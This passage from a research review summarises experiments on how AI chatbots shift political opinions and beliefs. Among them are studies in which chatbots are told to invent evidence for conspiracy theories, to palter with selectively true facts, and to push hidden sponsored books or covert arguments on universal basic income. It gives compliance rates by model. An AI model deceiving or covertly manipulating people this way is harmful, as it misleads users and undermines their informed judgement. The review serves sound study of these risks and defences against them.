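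Tailoring had a small effect this time. The researchers tried three methods, ranging from adding the person's explanation of their views to the instructions, to training on nine further facts such as age and party. None added as much as a full point. Together with the earlier null results, this is fairly strong evidence against the fear that chatbots will persuade mainly by exploiting personal information about each user. The evidence doesn't cover a companion chatbot that can draw on a year of private conversations.

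The models also did badly with some techniques that political scientists have found effective between people. "Moral reframing" puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and "deep canvassing" relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories. Models told to use either technique were less persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive.

### Candidates, countries and campaign advertisements

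Opinions about well-known politicians should be harder to shift than opinions about policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this during three election campaigns and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. Each participant exchanged messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

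About two months before the 2024 election, 2,306 Americans took part in an experiment with chatbots that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump, though Czarnek gives 2.3 points in *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* (Science in Poland). The effect is modest by either figure, and about a third of it remained a month later.

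In the week before the April 2025 election, 1,530 Canadians talked with a chatbot that supported either Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre. The chatbot moved voters who opposed its candidate about 10 points toward him.

The effect was again about 10 points among 2,118 Poles who talked with chatbots arguing for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki in the two weeks before the May 2025 presidential election.

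David Rand, one of the paper's senior authors, said that about one person in ten in Canada and Poland changed their voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the US (News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*). This difference is more likely due to Americans having already heard nearly everything about Trump than to their being harder to persuade. The largest shift was among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a local ballot measure on psychedelic drugs (Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*). In the same experiments, people who knew less about politics changed their views more.

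The American effect was still about four times as large as the effect of television and online advertisements in 2016 and 2020. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) estimates that political advertising realistically shifts votes by less than one point. But these comparisons are between participants in different studies, and people who agree to chat for ten minutes may be easier to persuade than people who see an advertisement.

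Two studies from overlapping teams at Yale compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a conversation with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Newer models did better in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven of them on 19,145 people. The issues were whether to raise the minimum wage and whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. On the college question, an advertisement raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3.

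For the minimum wage, the figures were 5.9 and 13.6, but this comparison is less exact because a technical fault had replaced the video with a blank page, and the researchers estimated the video's effect from an earlier survey. A conversation also takes much longer than a short video, so the result is better evidence about the effect of a whole conversation or video than about the effect per minute.

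The models differed consistently. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised agreement by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. These figures are based on people who switched sides, so they aren't comparable with average shifts on a 100-point scale.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Most people recruited from a survey website are not good at changing minds, so an AI that beats them proves little. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited stronger opponents. They held a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 members of the public and kept the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. The third group was professional canvassers,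 who had held a median of about 10,000 doorstep and street conversations.

In the study, 6,923 people chatted by text with strangers or with AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All the conversations used the same chat program, and the participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

| Human persuader | Shift against control group (points) | Chatbots' lead (points) |
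|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During eight hours of coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, saw which of their own conversations had worked, and looked up what it would have written in their place. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their results improved slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

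Limiting the AI to a debater's message length and pace had a much clearer effect, cutting its lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to zero. Without those limits, the AI produced 294 words in under a second, while a debater wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half. This suggests that the AI's lead came from fitting many more sentences into the same conversation, rather than from arguing better than a world-class debater sentence for sentence.

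The study's setup limits how far the result applies. The program blocked copying and pasting, and people couldn't type while they waited for a reply, so a real campaigner with a folder of prepared answers would be faster. The canvassers had also built their skills face to face, where they don't have to pause for 90 seconds to type. The study shows that chatbots beat experts at persuading strangers in typed conversation, the form of persuasion that suits chatbots best.

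The effects had mostly faded when the team questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Do facts do the persuading?

These results fit the information-density account, which holds that chatbots persuade mainly because they make so many checkable factual claims. Information density is the number of such claims in a message or conversation.

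A good deal of evidence supports it. In the British study of 707 issues, the instructions that led the AI to make more claims also made it more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Across all the study's conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. When Lin and colleagues barred their chatbots from using facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. In the contest with experts, the slowed-down AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and participants said they had learned less and heard weaker arguments. After the researchers accounted for the number of claims, whether a human or a machine had made them no longer made a measurable difference.

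These experiments don't fully isolate the effect of the factual claims, though. Slowing the AI changed the speed and length of its replies as well as the facts in them. Chen, Kalla and Le object that a model forbidden to use facts may perform worse in general. Their own results are the main evidence against a general rule that arguing with information is more persuasive. They tested the instruction that had worked best in the British study, which was to argue with information, and found no advantage across all seven models. It seemed to help Claude and Grok slightly, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. When they had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations, prominent use of sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people changed their opinions.

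The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Chen and colleagues rated how prominent evidence was on a five-point scale instead of counting claims, so conversations with 15 and 40 facts could have received the same score. They found that persuasion was most strongly linked to calls to action, such as a suggestion to phone a state representative. But a chatbot is more likely to suggest that to someone it has already persuaded, so the persuasion could have caused the suggestion.

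Adding more claims also seems to have diminishing returns. At 0.3 points per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the slowed-down AI's effect on opinions by about 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2. This is only a rough check, because the two studies may not have counted claims in the same way.

It is also not known why more claims persuade. Each claim might add a little weight. A longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing, which would be a crude form of tailoring without personal data. Or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case without examining the items. The evidence supports the account well as a description of how chatbots have shifted political opinions, but less well as an explanation. An experiment that varied the number of claims but kept length and speed the same would help to test the explanation.

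### More persuasion, less accuracy

If people respond to the number of claims, the accuracy of those claims matters a great deal. In the British study, a fact-checking model rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

But accuracy fell in the settings that persuaded best. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was also much more persuasive than the older version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

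The researchers estimated the effect of a chatbot with every setting at its most persuasive. It would move people by 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average chatbot in the study made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A conversation would therefore contain six or seven false claims instead of roughly one, but also about 15 accurate claims instead of five, so it is hard to say whether the listener would end up better or worse informed.

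Rand suggests that a chatbot pressed to produce more and more evidence runs out of real evidence and starts making things up. The falsehoods would then be a by-product of the persuasion rather than its cause. In a further test that supports this, a large open model told to use invented information made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Readers don't seem to notice the difference between true and false claims. In the contest with experts, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were linked as closely as true ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

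This may be the most important result in these studies for misinformation. Developers can train a model to refuse a request for lies, but a campaign can ask for a persuasive, factual case for its candidate and still get several falsehoods. Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to stick to the facts, yet found false claims in all three countries, with more from the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates. Czarnek suggests that the models reproduce an imbalance in what people on each side already share online. If so, the accuracy of a chatbot's case depends partly on the information environment it learned from.

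The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy doesn't always hold. Training open models to imitate successful conversations made them about 5 percentage points more accurate and no less persuasive. In the 2026 contest, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

### From opinions to actions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign petitions, which takes slightly more effort than moving a few points on an opinion scale. After a conversation of about seven minutes, British participants could go to a separate website and sign a real petition with their name and email address, on topics such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. The study collected 17,950 responses in two experiments. In the first, people who had talked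 with a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points.

Across the 15 versions of the first experiment, the effect on opinions had practically no correlation with the effect on signatures. Facts about the issue were among the best ways to shift opinions, but in the second experiment they were the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures (16.2 points). A mixture of all the strategies was the most effective (23.7 points).

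The chatbots changed the opinions of people who had disagreed, but got signatures mainly from people who were already sympathetic. This makes sense if persuading people and getting them to act are different tasks. Someone who already opposes nuclear weapons doesn't need more facts about them, and may only need to be told that they can sign now. A campaign that spreads falsehoods could likewise achieve more by rousing its existing believers to act than by winning converts, and opinion surveys would miss this effect.

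The result was similar for donations. In the contest with experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had any detectable effect on a new donation.

In all these experiments, the chatbot argued its case openly. Covert persuasion, in which a chatbot slips its arguments into a conversation about something else, is harder to guard against. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested something close to it with 2,012 readers choosing an e-book. One in five titles was secretly sponsored. When readers used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. When they used a chatbot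 told to promote those books, 61.2% did. When the chatbot was also told to hide the promotion, the figure fell to 40.7%, but only 14.6% of people noticed any bias. Few people have firm views about which e-book to read next, so there is little reason to expect effects this large on votes.

### A short warning helps

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning as a defence. Before talking to a chatbot, some of their 3,208 American participants read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can instruct the models to persuade or manipulate. The chatbot then argued against the participant's view on housing policy or one of 15 other political questions.

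The warning cut the change in opinion by 48%. Also revealing which side the chatbot would take made no measurable difference. People's general trust in AI hardly changed.

"About half" slightly overstates the warning's effect. The average reduction was 2.1 points, and opinions in the groups without a warning moved by 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. The two averages weight the topics differently. But the 8.4 points include some of the natural drift described earlier, because the chatbot nearly always argued against people's starting position. The warning may therefore have removed more than a quarter of the real persuasion.

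In the bookshop experiment, a clear "Sponsored" label and a notice that the chatbot would promote some titles lowered the share of sponsored choices only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps people don't mind being steered toward a book they expect to enjoy.

A warning could also make people less likely to accept accurate information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued against people's economic misconceptions and for the view most economists hold. It was less persuasive to people who had been led to see it as politically biased. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge this problem and say future lessons should make people more discerning, not just more sceptical.

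### What paid conversations cannot show

Almost everyone in these studies was paid to take part, which matters most for attention, one of the stages between a falsehood and its effects. Suppose a chatbot moves people by 13 points, but only 2% of voters would ever spend 14 minutes arguing about politics with it. The average shift across all voters would then be about a quarter of a point. If the effect faded as it did in the contest with experts, less than a twentieth of a point would remain by the following year.

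Participants in the British study could leave after two turns without losing their pay, but they stayed for seven on average, so people seem to find these conversations interesting once they are in one. Researchers have begun to study whether people would start one at home, in one case with an eight-week field experiment.

The experiments also leave out opposing arguments. Outside the laboratory, a voter who hears a chatbot's case for one candidate will also hear from friends, newspapers and perhaps a rival's chatbot. If both campaigns persuade equally well, much of the effect could cancel out. The studies don't show what happens when someone talks to the same chatbot every day. Repetition might keep the effect from fading, or people might get used to the chatbot and stop listening.

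Some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. This can't be the whole explanation, since part of the effect remained months later, when they had little reason to remember what the chatbot had argued.

The chatbots in these studies were also instructed to persuade, which ordinary assistants normally aren't. The results therefore show what a campaign could do with a chatbot, but provide little evidence about the effects of an ordinary assistant's accidental errors. Most of the studies measured opinions rather than beliefs about facts, and a person can become ten points more supportive of a higher minimum wage without coming to believe anything false. The main exceptions are the GPT-3 propaganda test and the study of economic misconceptions, which measured whether people accepted particular false or doubtful claims, as do the experiments on conspiracy beliefs.

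## Experiments comparing true and false claims

Experiments on political opinions provide little evidence about whether a model is as persuasive when it argues for a false claim as for a true one. It could be more persuasive for true claims, because they usually have more and better evidence and listeners may notice when an argument is weak. But a model arguing for a false claim can invent whatever evidence sounds most convincing, which could make up for this disadvantage.

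In an early comparison in 2023, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani showed people true and false tweets, some written by GPT-3 and some by Twitter users. People were more likely to recognise a true tweet as true if GPT-3 had written it, but less likely to recognise a false tweet as false.

A year later, Costello, Pennycook and Rand published *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and a chatbot argued against those reasons. Corrections of conspiracy theories usually have modest effects, which often shrink or vanish among committed believers, but these conversations reduced belief by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. Later results have been smaller on average. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites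 a pooled reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. That figure comes from the AI Trials Observatory, a review of randomised trials that Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg continually update.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans to find out why the conversations work, removing one possible cause at a time. They told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the exchange to others as a debate. In other versions, they halved the length of the replies or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the model to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments. Most of these comparisons could not reliably detect a loss of less than about half the effect, so they may have missed smaller ones.

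Most of the effect therefore seems to come from facts, which broadly fits the information-density account. But the result doesn't show whether people respond to good evidence or to anything that looks like evidence.

### One model arguing both sides

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 went on to talk with a chatbot, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In three of the studies, the chatbot's instructions allowed it to invent evidence for its side.

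Participants typically sent four or five messages, and half the conversations in the first three studies lasted less than six minutes. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a chatbot that argued for a theory was nearly always promoting a falsehood.

Study 1 tested a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed on 1,092 participants. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size could easily be due to chance. Study 2 repeated the test on 814 people with the standard GPT-4o that OpenAI offered at the time. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against it. The standard model's safeguards hardly mattered, because it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed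 to.

These studies had no control group. The researchers relied on earlier experiments, in which people who chatted about something unrelated barely changed their beliefs. Any natural drift in belief would make one effect look larger and the other smaller. If belief would have fallen by 2 points anyway, the actual effects in Study 1 would be a rise of 15.6 points and a fall of 10.1. The evidence that chatbots can push belief in both directions is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so equally well.

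Expressing the effects in standard deviations also makes them look larger than they are. Both exceed one standard deviation in Study 1, but the researchers admitted only people near the middle of the scale, which reduced the standard deviation of answers to about 11 points. If it were 30 points, a rise of 13.6 points would be 0.45 standard deviations.

In Study 1, the chatbot produced large changes in belief more often when it argued against a false theory than when it argued for one, a difference that the averages don't show. Among people who heard the case against their theory, 16% changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a false theory made many people think it might have some truth to it, while arguing against one led a smaller number to largely abandon it.

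In the first two studies, participants preferred the chatbot that misled them by arguing for the theory. They rated its arguments as stronger and its manner as less adversarial. In Study 1, they also gave it 6.2 out of 10 for providing new information, compared with 5.1 for the chatbot that argued against the theory. One likely reason is that participants had picked a theory they found partly credible, so the misleading chatbot was agreeing with them. The preference may not be general, since the chatbot that argued against the theory received higher ratings in the paper's pooled analysis of all four studies.

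### An instruction to use only accurate claims

Study 3 gave ordinary GPT-4o the same two tasks but told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted a theory, the share of clearly false claims dropped from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6. The model remained about as good at arguing against theories, lowering belief by 11.0 points.

Costello and colleagues did not randomly assign participants to Study 2 or Study 3, and those in Study 3 were about 11 years younger on average. But a difference between the samples would probably also have changed the effect of arguing against theories, which stayed nearly the same.

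The truth instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, GPT-4o failed to promote the theory as asked, often because it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the other 85%, the model promoted the theory but raised belief by only about 7.6 points, 64% of its effect without the truth instruction. On these figures, weaker arguments account for about 4.3 points of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6, and the conversations in which the model didn't comply account for the other 3. The researchers put more weight on noncompliance than this arithmetic suggests.

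The instruction is limited as a safeguard because whoever sets up the chatbot decides whether to include it. A company worried about accidental misinformation can add this one sentence and probably benefit, but a propagandist will leave it out. Protection against propagandists has to come from the model's training, and Study 4 tested how much of this protection four leading models had. Each of its 1,272 participants talked with one of the models, and the instructions again allowed the model to invent evidence.

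| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried | Clearly false claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When told to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. OpenAI's older GPT-4o had almost always complied, so a developer can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of request. The other three companies' models show that more capable models don't automatically resist it. When told to argue against the theory, those three models lowered belief in it by 17 to 25 points.

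Claude made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini, yet belief rose at least as much among the people it talked to. The three models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish whether false claims make a chatbot more persuasive, but it is consistent with the earlier finding that permission to invent information didn't make an open model more persuasive. A chatbot's rate of false claims is therefore a poor guide to how much it will mislead people.

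### Misleading with true statements

With the truth instruction, GPT-4o still raised belief in theories that were mostly false. Even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, belief rose by 10.7 points in Study 1 and 11.5 points in Study 2. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression.

In the case of the small-town mayor who resigned overnight, a chatbot might report that a construction firm paid the mayor's brother £40,000 last month, that the council awarded the firm a contract in the spring, and that the council discussed the resignation behind closed doors. All of this could be true, but the chatbot might leave out that the brother runs the only paving business in town, that the council always discusses personnel matters in private, and that the mayor has been seriously ill since the summer. The listener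 will then suspect a bribe even if the chatbot never mentions one.

A simple calculation shows how much selection can matter. Suppose ten independent facts bear on whether there was a bribe. Three are each twice as likely if there was one, and the other seven are each twice as likely if there wasn't. Someone who starts at even odds and hears all ten should end with odds of 2³ to 2⁷, or 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. Someone who hears only the first three should end with odds of 8 to 1, or about 89%. This second person has drawn a reasonable conclusion from true statements, and was wrong only to assume that the chatbot hadn't chosen which facts to share.

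Checking claims one by one can't detect a misleading selection of facts. A fact-checker who looks up the payment, the contract and the closed meeting will mark all three as correct, and software that averages the ratings will give the conversation a perfect score. The checker would also have to know which facts were missing and judge what the whole account implies. That takes more work than looking up a claim and requires knowledge of the subject, which may be scarce in a town without a newspaper. The truth instruction is limited in the same way, because it makes individual claims more accurate but doesn't guarantee a fair selection.

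### Corrections

After measuring the change in belief, the researchers told everyone who had talked with a promoting chatbot that it had probably given them false information. In a new conversation, GPT-4o then used the first conversation's transcript to rebut the false claims one by one. In Study 1, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In Study 2, belief ended up 3.2 points below its starting level.

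One participant in Study 2 began with 49% confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. This rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction.

The false beliefs were easy to reverse, but under conditions that rarely exist outside the experiment. The correction came minutes after the falsehood, from a system that had the full text of what the person had read. Before the correction, participants also had to confirm that they understood they had probably seen false claims, and this notice may explain much of the reversal. Someone whom a chatbot misleads in a private conversation normally gets no such notice. A developer that discovered a serious error could in principle send a correction to the affected users, since it may still hold the transcripts, but a propagandist running their own chatbot wouldn't.

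The researchers had little ethical choice but to correct participants immediately, so their studies can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted. In the contest between chatbots and expert persuaders, the chatbots' effect on political opinions mostly faded within months. Beliefs about conspiracies might also fade, or they might last if nothing contradicts them.

### Private beliefs and public posts

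A false belief does more damage if the person who holds it passes it on. In Study 4, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before the conversation and another afterwards, and said how likely they would be to publish each. Five language models rated whether the posts supported or opposed the theory.

Here chatbots were much more persuasive when they argued for the truth. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to publish a post opposing it rose by 22.2. When chatbots promoted the theory, Claude and Grok raised the share willing to publish a supporting post by 8.8 and 8.5 points, but both increases could be due to chance. Gemini produced no clear change.

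Costello and colleagues estimate that arguing against a theory moved posts roughly three times as much as promoting it in conversations where the model followed its instructions. Their ratio for all conversations is 28 to one, which is so high partly because it counts GPT-5.2's refusals as failed attempts at promotion.

Differences in belief can't explain the gap, since the chatbots moved belief about equally far in both directions. The gap was just as large among people whose belief hadn't moved toward the chatbot's position. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about posting something that might be false because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. For example, someone whose confidence in a theory has risen from 50% to 65% might find it intriguing but still not want to endorse it publicly.

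Participants' friends would never see the posts, which were imaginary, but the researchers cite earlier work in which people's stated willingness to share predicted what they actually shared reasonably well. A bigger problem is that the study left out firm believers, who may worry much less about how a conspiracy post will look to others.

Reluctance to share offers less protection against a chatbot's falsehoods, which don't have to spread from person to person. Someone can also act on a belief without posting about it, for instance by skipping a vaccination.

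### Assistants that are always wrong

Each conspiracy study involved a single persuasive conversation, but in ordinary life people use the same assistant repeatedly and might learn whether it deserves their trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with one right and one wrong answer. Participants first answered 30 questions alone and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot. On the first four, depending on the group, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it argued against the participant's own answer in every group.

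In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. The chatbot's answer to the fifth question was accepted by 95% of students when its first four answers had been right and by 61% when all four had been wrong. The students had felt unsure about the fifth question, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

Another 128 students went through the same procedure without seeing the correct answers. This time the chatbot's record made almost no difference. It persuaded 90% of the students if it had always been right and 89% if it had always been wrong.

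The third experiment was a harder test. Its last question was now the one that participants had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the chatbot argued for the wrong answer.

| Did participants see the correct answers? | Persuaded by a chatbot that had always been right | Persuaded by a chatbot that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

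The difference in the second row could be due to chance. Either way, without feedback nearly half the students gave up a correct and confident answer on the advice of a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row.

In the first two experiments, trust was high from the beginning and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Such evidence is scarce in everyday use, because people mostly ask about things they don't know, and it may take months to find out that advice about a diet or an investment was bad. The surrounding information environment can supply some of this evidence. Someone who asks a chatbot why the mayor resigned can learn whether the answer was right from a reporter's account the next day, but only if a reporter covers the town. This is an inference from experiments with American students, but it would help explain why the same chatbot might do more harm where false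 claims are less likely to be corrected.

People in these experiments were somewhat better at noticing errors than their choices suggest. Even without feedback, students in the second experiment said the always-wrong chatbot made mistakes more often than the always-right one, but they followed its advice just as readily.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Across all conversations, GPT-5 won people over 83% of the time and the humans 65%. On the last question, the human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The experiment was too small to establish that truth mattered less for GPT-5 than for the humans. If it did, the reason may be that a person defending a wrong answer in physics runs out of things to say, while a model can keep producing plausible arguments.

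*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which 477 people tried what they thought was a new health assistant. The assistant gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the assistant wrote more conversationally.

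Some versions of the assistant offered a way to check its answers. A small icon warning of possible errors did not reduce trust. Nearly half of the people who were given a verification button clicked it, and only they became more sceptical. They may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the button may have had less effect than this result suggests.

### People who already have an opinion

All four studies that compared promotion with debunking admitted only people who were unsure about their theory, because believers and sceptics differ in many ways. Comparing attempts to talk believers out of a theory with attempts to talk sceptics into one would mix up the effect of a claim's truth with the effect of those differences.

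But the restriction may have hidden an advantage for the truth. Jones and colleagues found no such advantage on questions that people felt unsure about, but it could be large on questions they felt sure about. In the first conversations of their first two experiments, which were all about questions people felt sure about, the chatbot persuaded 84% of the people who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. The third experiment showed a similar gap, though only after the first conversation. When the chatbot stated an answer without giving reasons, being right didn't make it more persuasive. This suggests that people test arguments against what they already know about a subject, which those who know little can't do. If so, a chatbot that promotes falsehoods is most dangerous on unfamiliar subjects and in breaking news.

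Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. A conversation with an AI that fact-checked their particular claim reduced their confidence in it more than a simple statement that the claim was wrong. It made no significant difference whether the AI tailored its arguments to their information or to their values. Those who were most confident at first changed the most, although people who give extreme first answers tend to give more moderate ones later even without any intervention. There is less evidence on what happens when a chatbot tries to make a believer more certain or persuade a sceptic of a falsehood.

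Some undecided participants were much easier to persuade than others. Costello and colleagues measured the gap between how strongly a person would believe a theory after hearing the case for it and after hearing the case against it. This gap ranged from about 18 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants to 39 in the most persuadable. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions, and those who used it often were harder to persuade. Political views, religion and age made no reliable difference.

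These participants were all American and mostly white, and they came from an online marketplace for survey respondents. If trust in AI has the same effect elsewhere, chatbots should have more influence in countries where people trust them more. That influence could help or harm people, depending on what the chatbots say.

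## Studies of chatbots in ordinary use

In the persuasion experiments described so far, participants were paid to discuss a set topic with a chatbot. In ordinary use, people mostly ask about everyday matters such as recipes, spreadsheets and sore knees. A company that wanted to change their politics through its chatbot would have to wait for a suitable moment or force the subject on them. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok forced the subject in May 2025, when it inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues tested a less intrusive approach, in which a chatbot argues for a political position only when the conversation offers an opening.

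### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In the summer of 2026 the team emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. The team had built its own assistant, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and had web search, voice and most other features of a commercial product. Participants could import a summary of their preferences from the assistant they already used. For the first four weeks they did small paid tasks with the new assistant, such as planning a trip, to get used to it, and their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

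The researchers then randomly divided the 3,160 people who were active enough into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or poverty. Another 1,106 people used the assistant without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but during the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

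Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it fits naturally into conversations about work and money. They also paid each participant $4 for every week with at least ten conversations.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
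| Change in opinion (points on a five-point scale) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical length of the argument in one conversation (words) | 54 | 212 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its margin of error runs from zero to 0.069 standard deviations, and the change of one percentage point could easily be due to chance. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed no effect and no sign of one building up. But the experiment was large enough to rule out a big effect, since even 0.069 standard deviations is less than a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation.

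### Why so little got through

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. The share reached 60% by the end, which they estimate would have taken another 11 weeks without these additions. Even with the additions, the assistant mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. Arguments in favour were easier to work into conversations than arguments against, probably because a proposed solution is a more natural response to a worry about losing a job than an objection to that solution.

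The figure of 0.034 is an average over the whole covert group, including people who never saw an argument about UBI. Dividing it by the increase in exposure gives the effect on those who did. The increase is a little smaller than 60 percentage points, because some mentions of UBI didn't argue the assigned side. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation that did by 51 points:

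0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This assumes that the instruction had no effect on anyone who never received such an argument, which seems reasonable.

If the people reached had moved as far as those in the overt conversation, the average for the whole group would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. The actual average was a fifth of that. Reaching only about half the group therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and the remaining factor of five must have another explanation.

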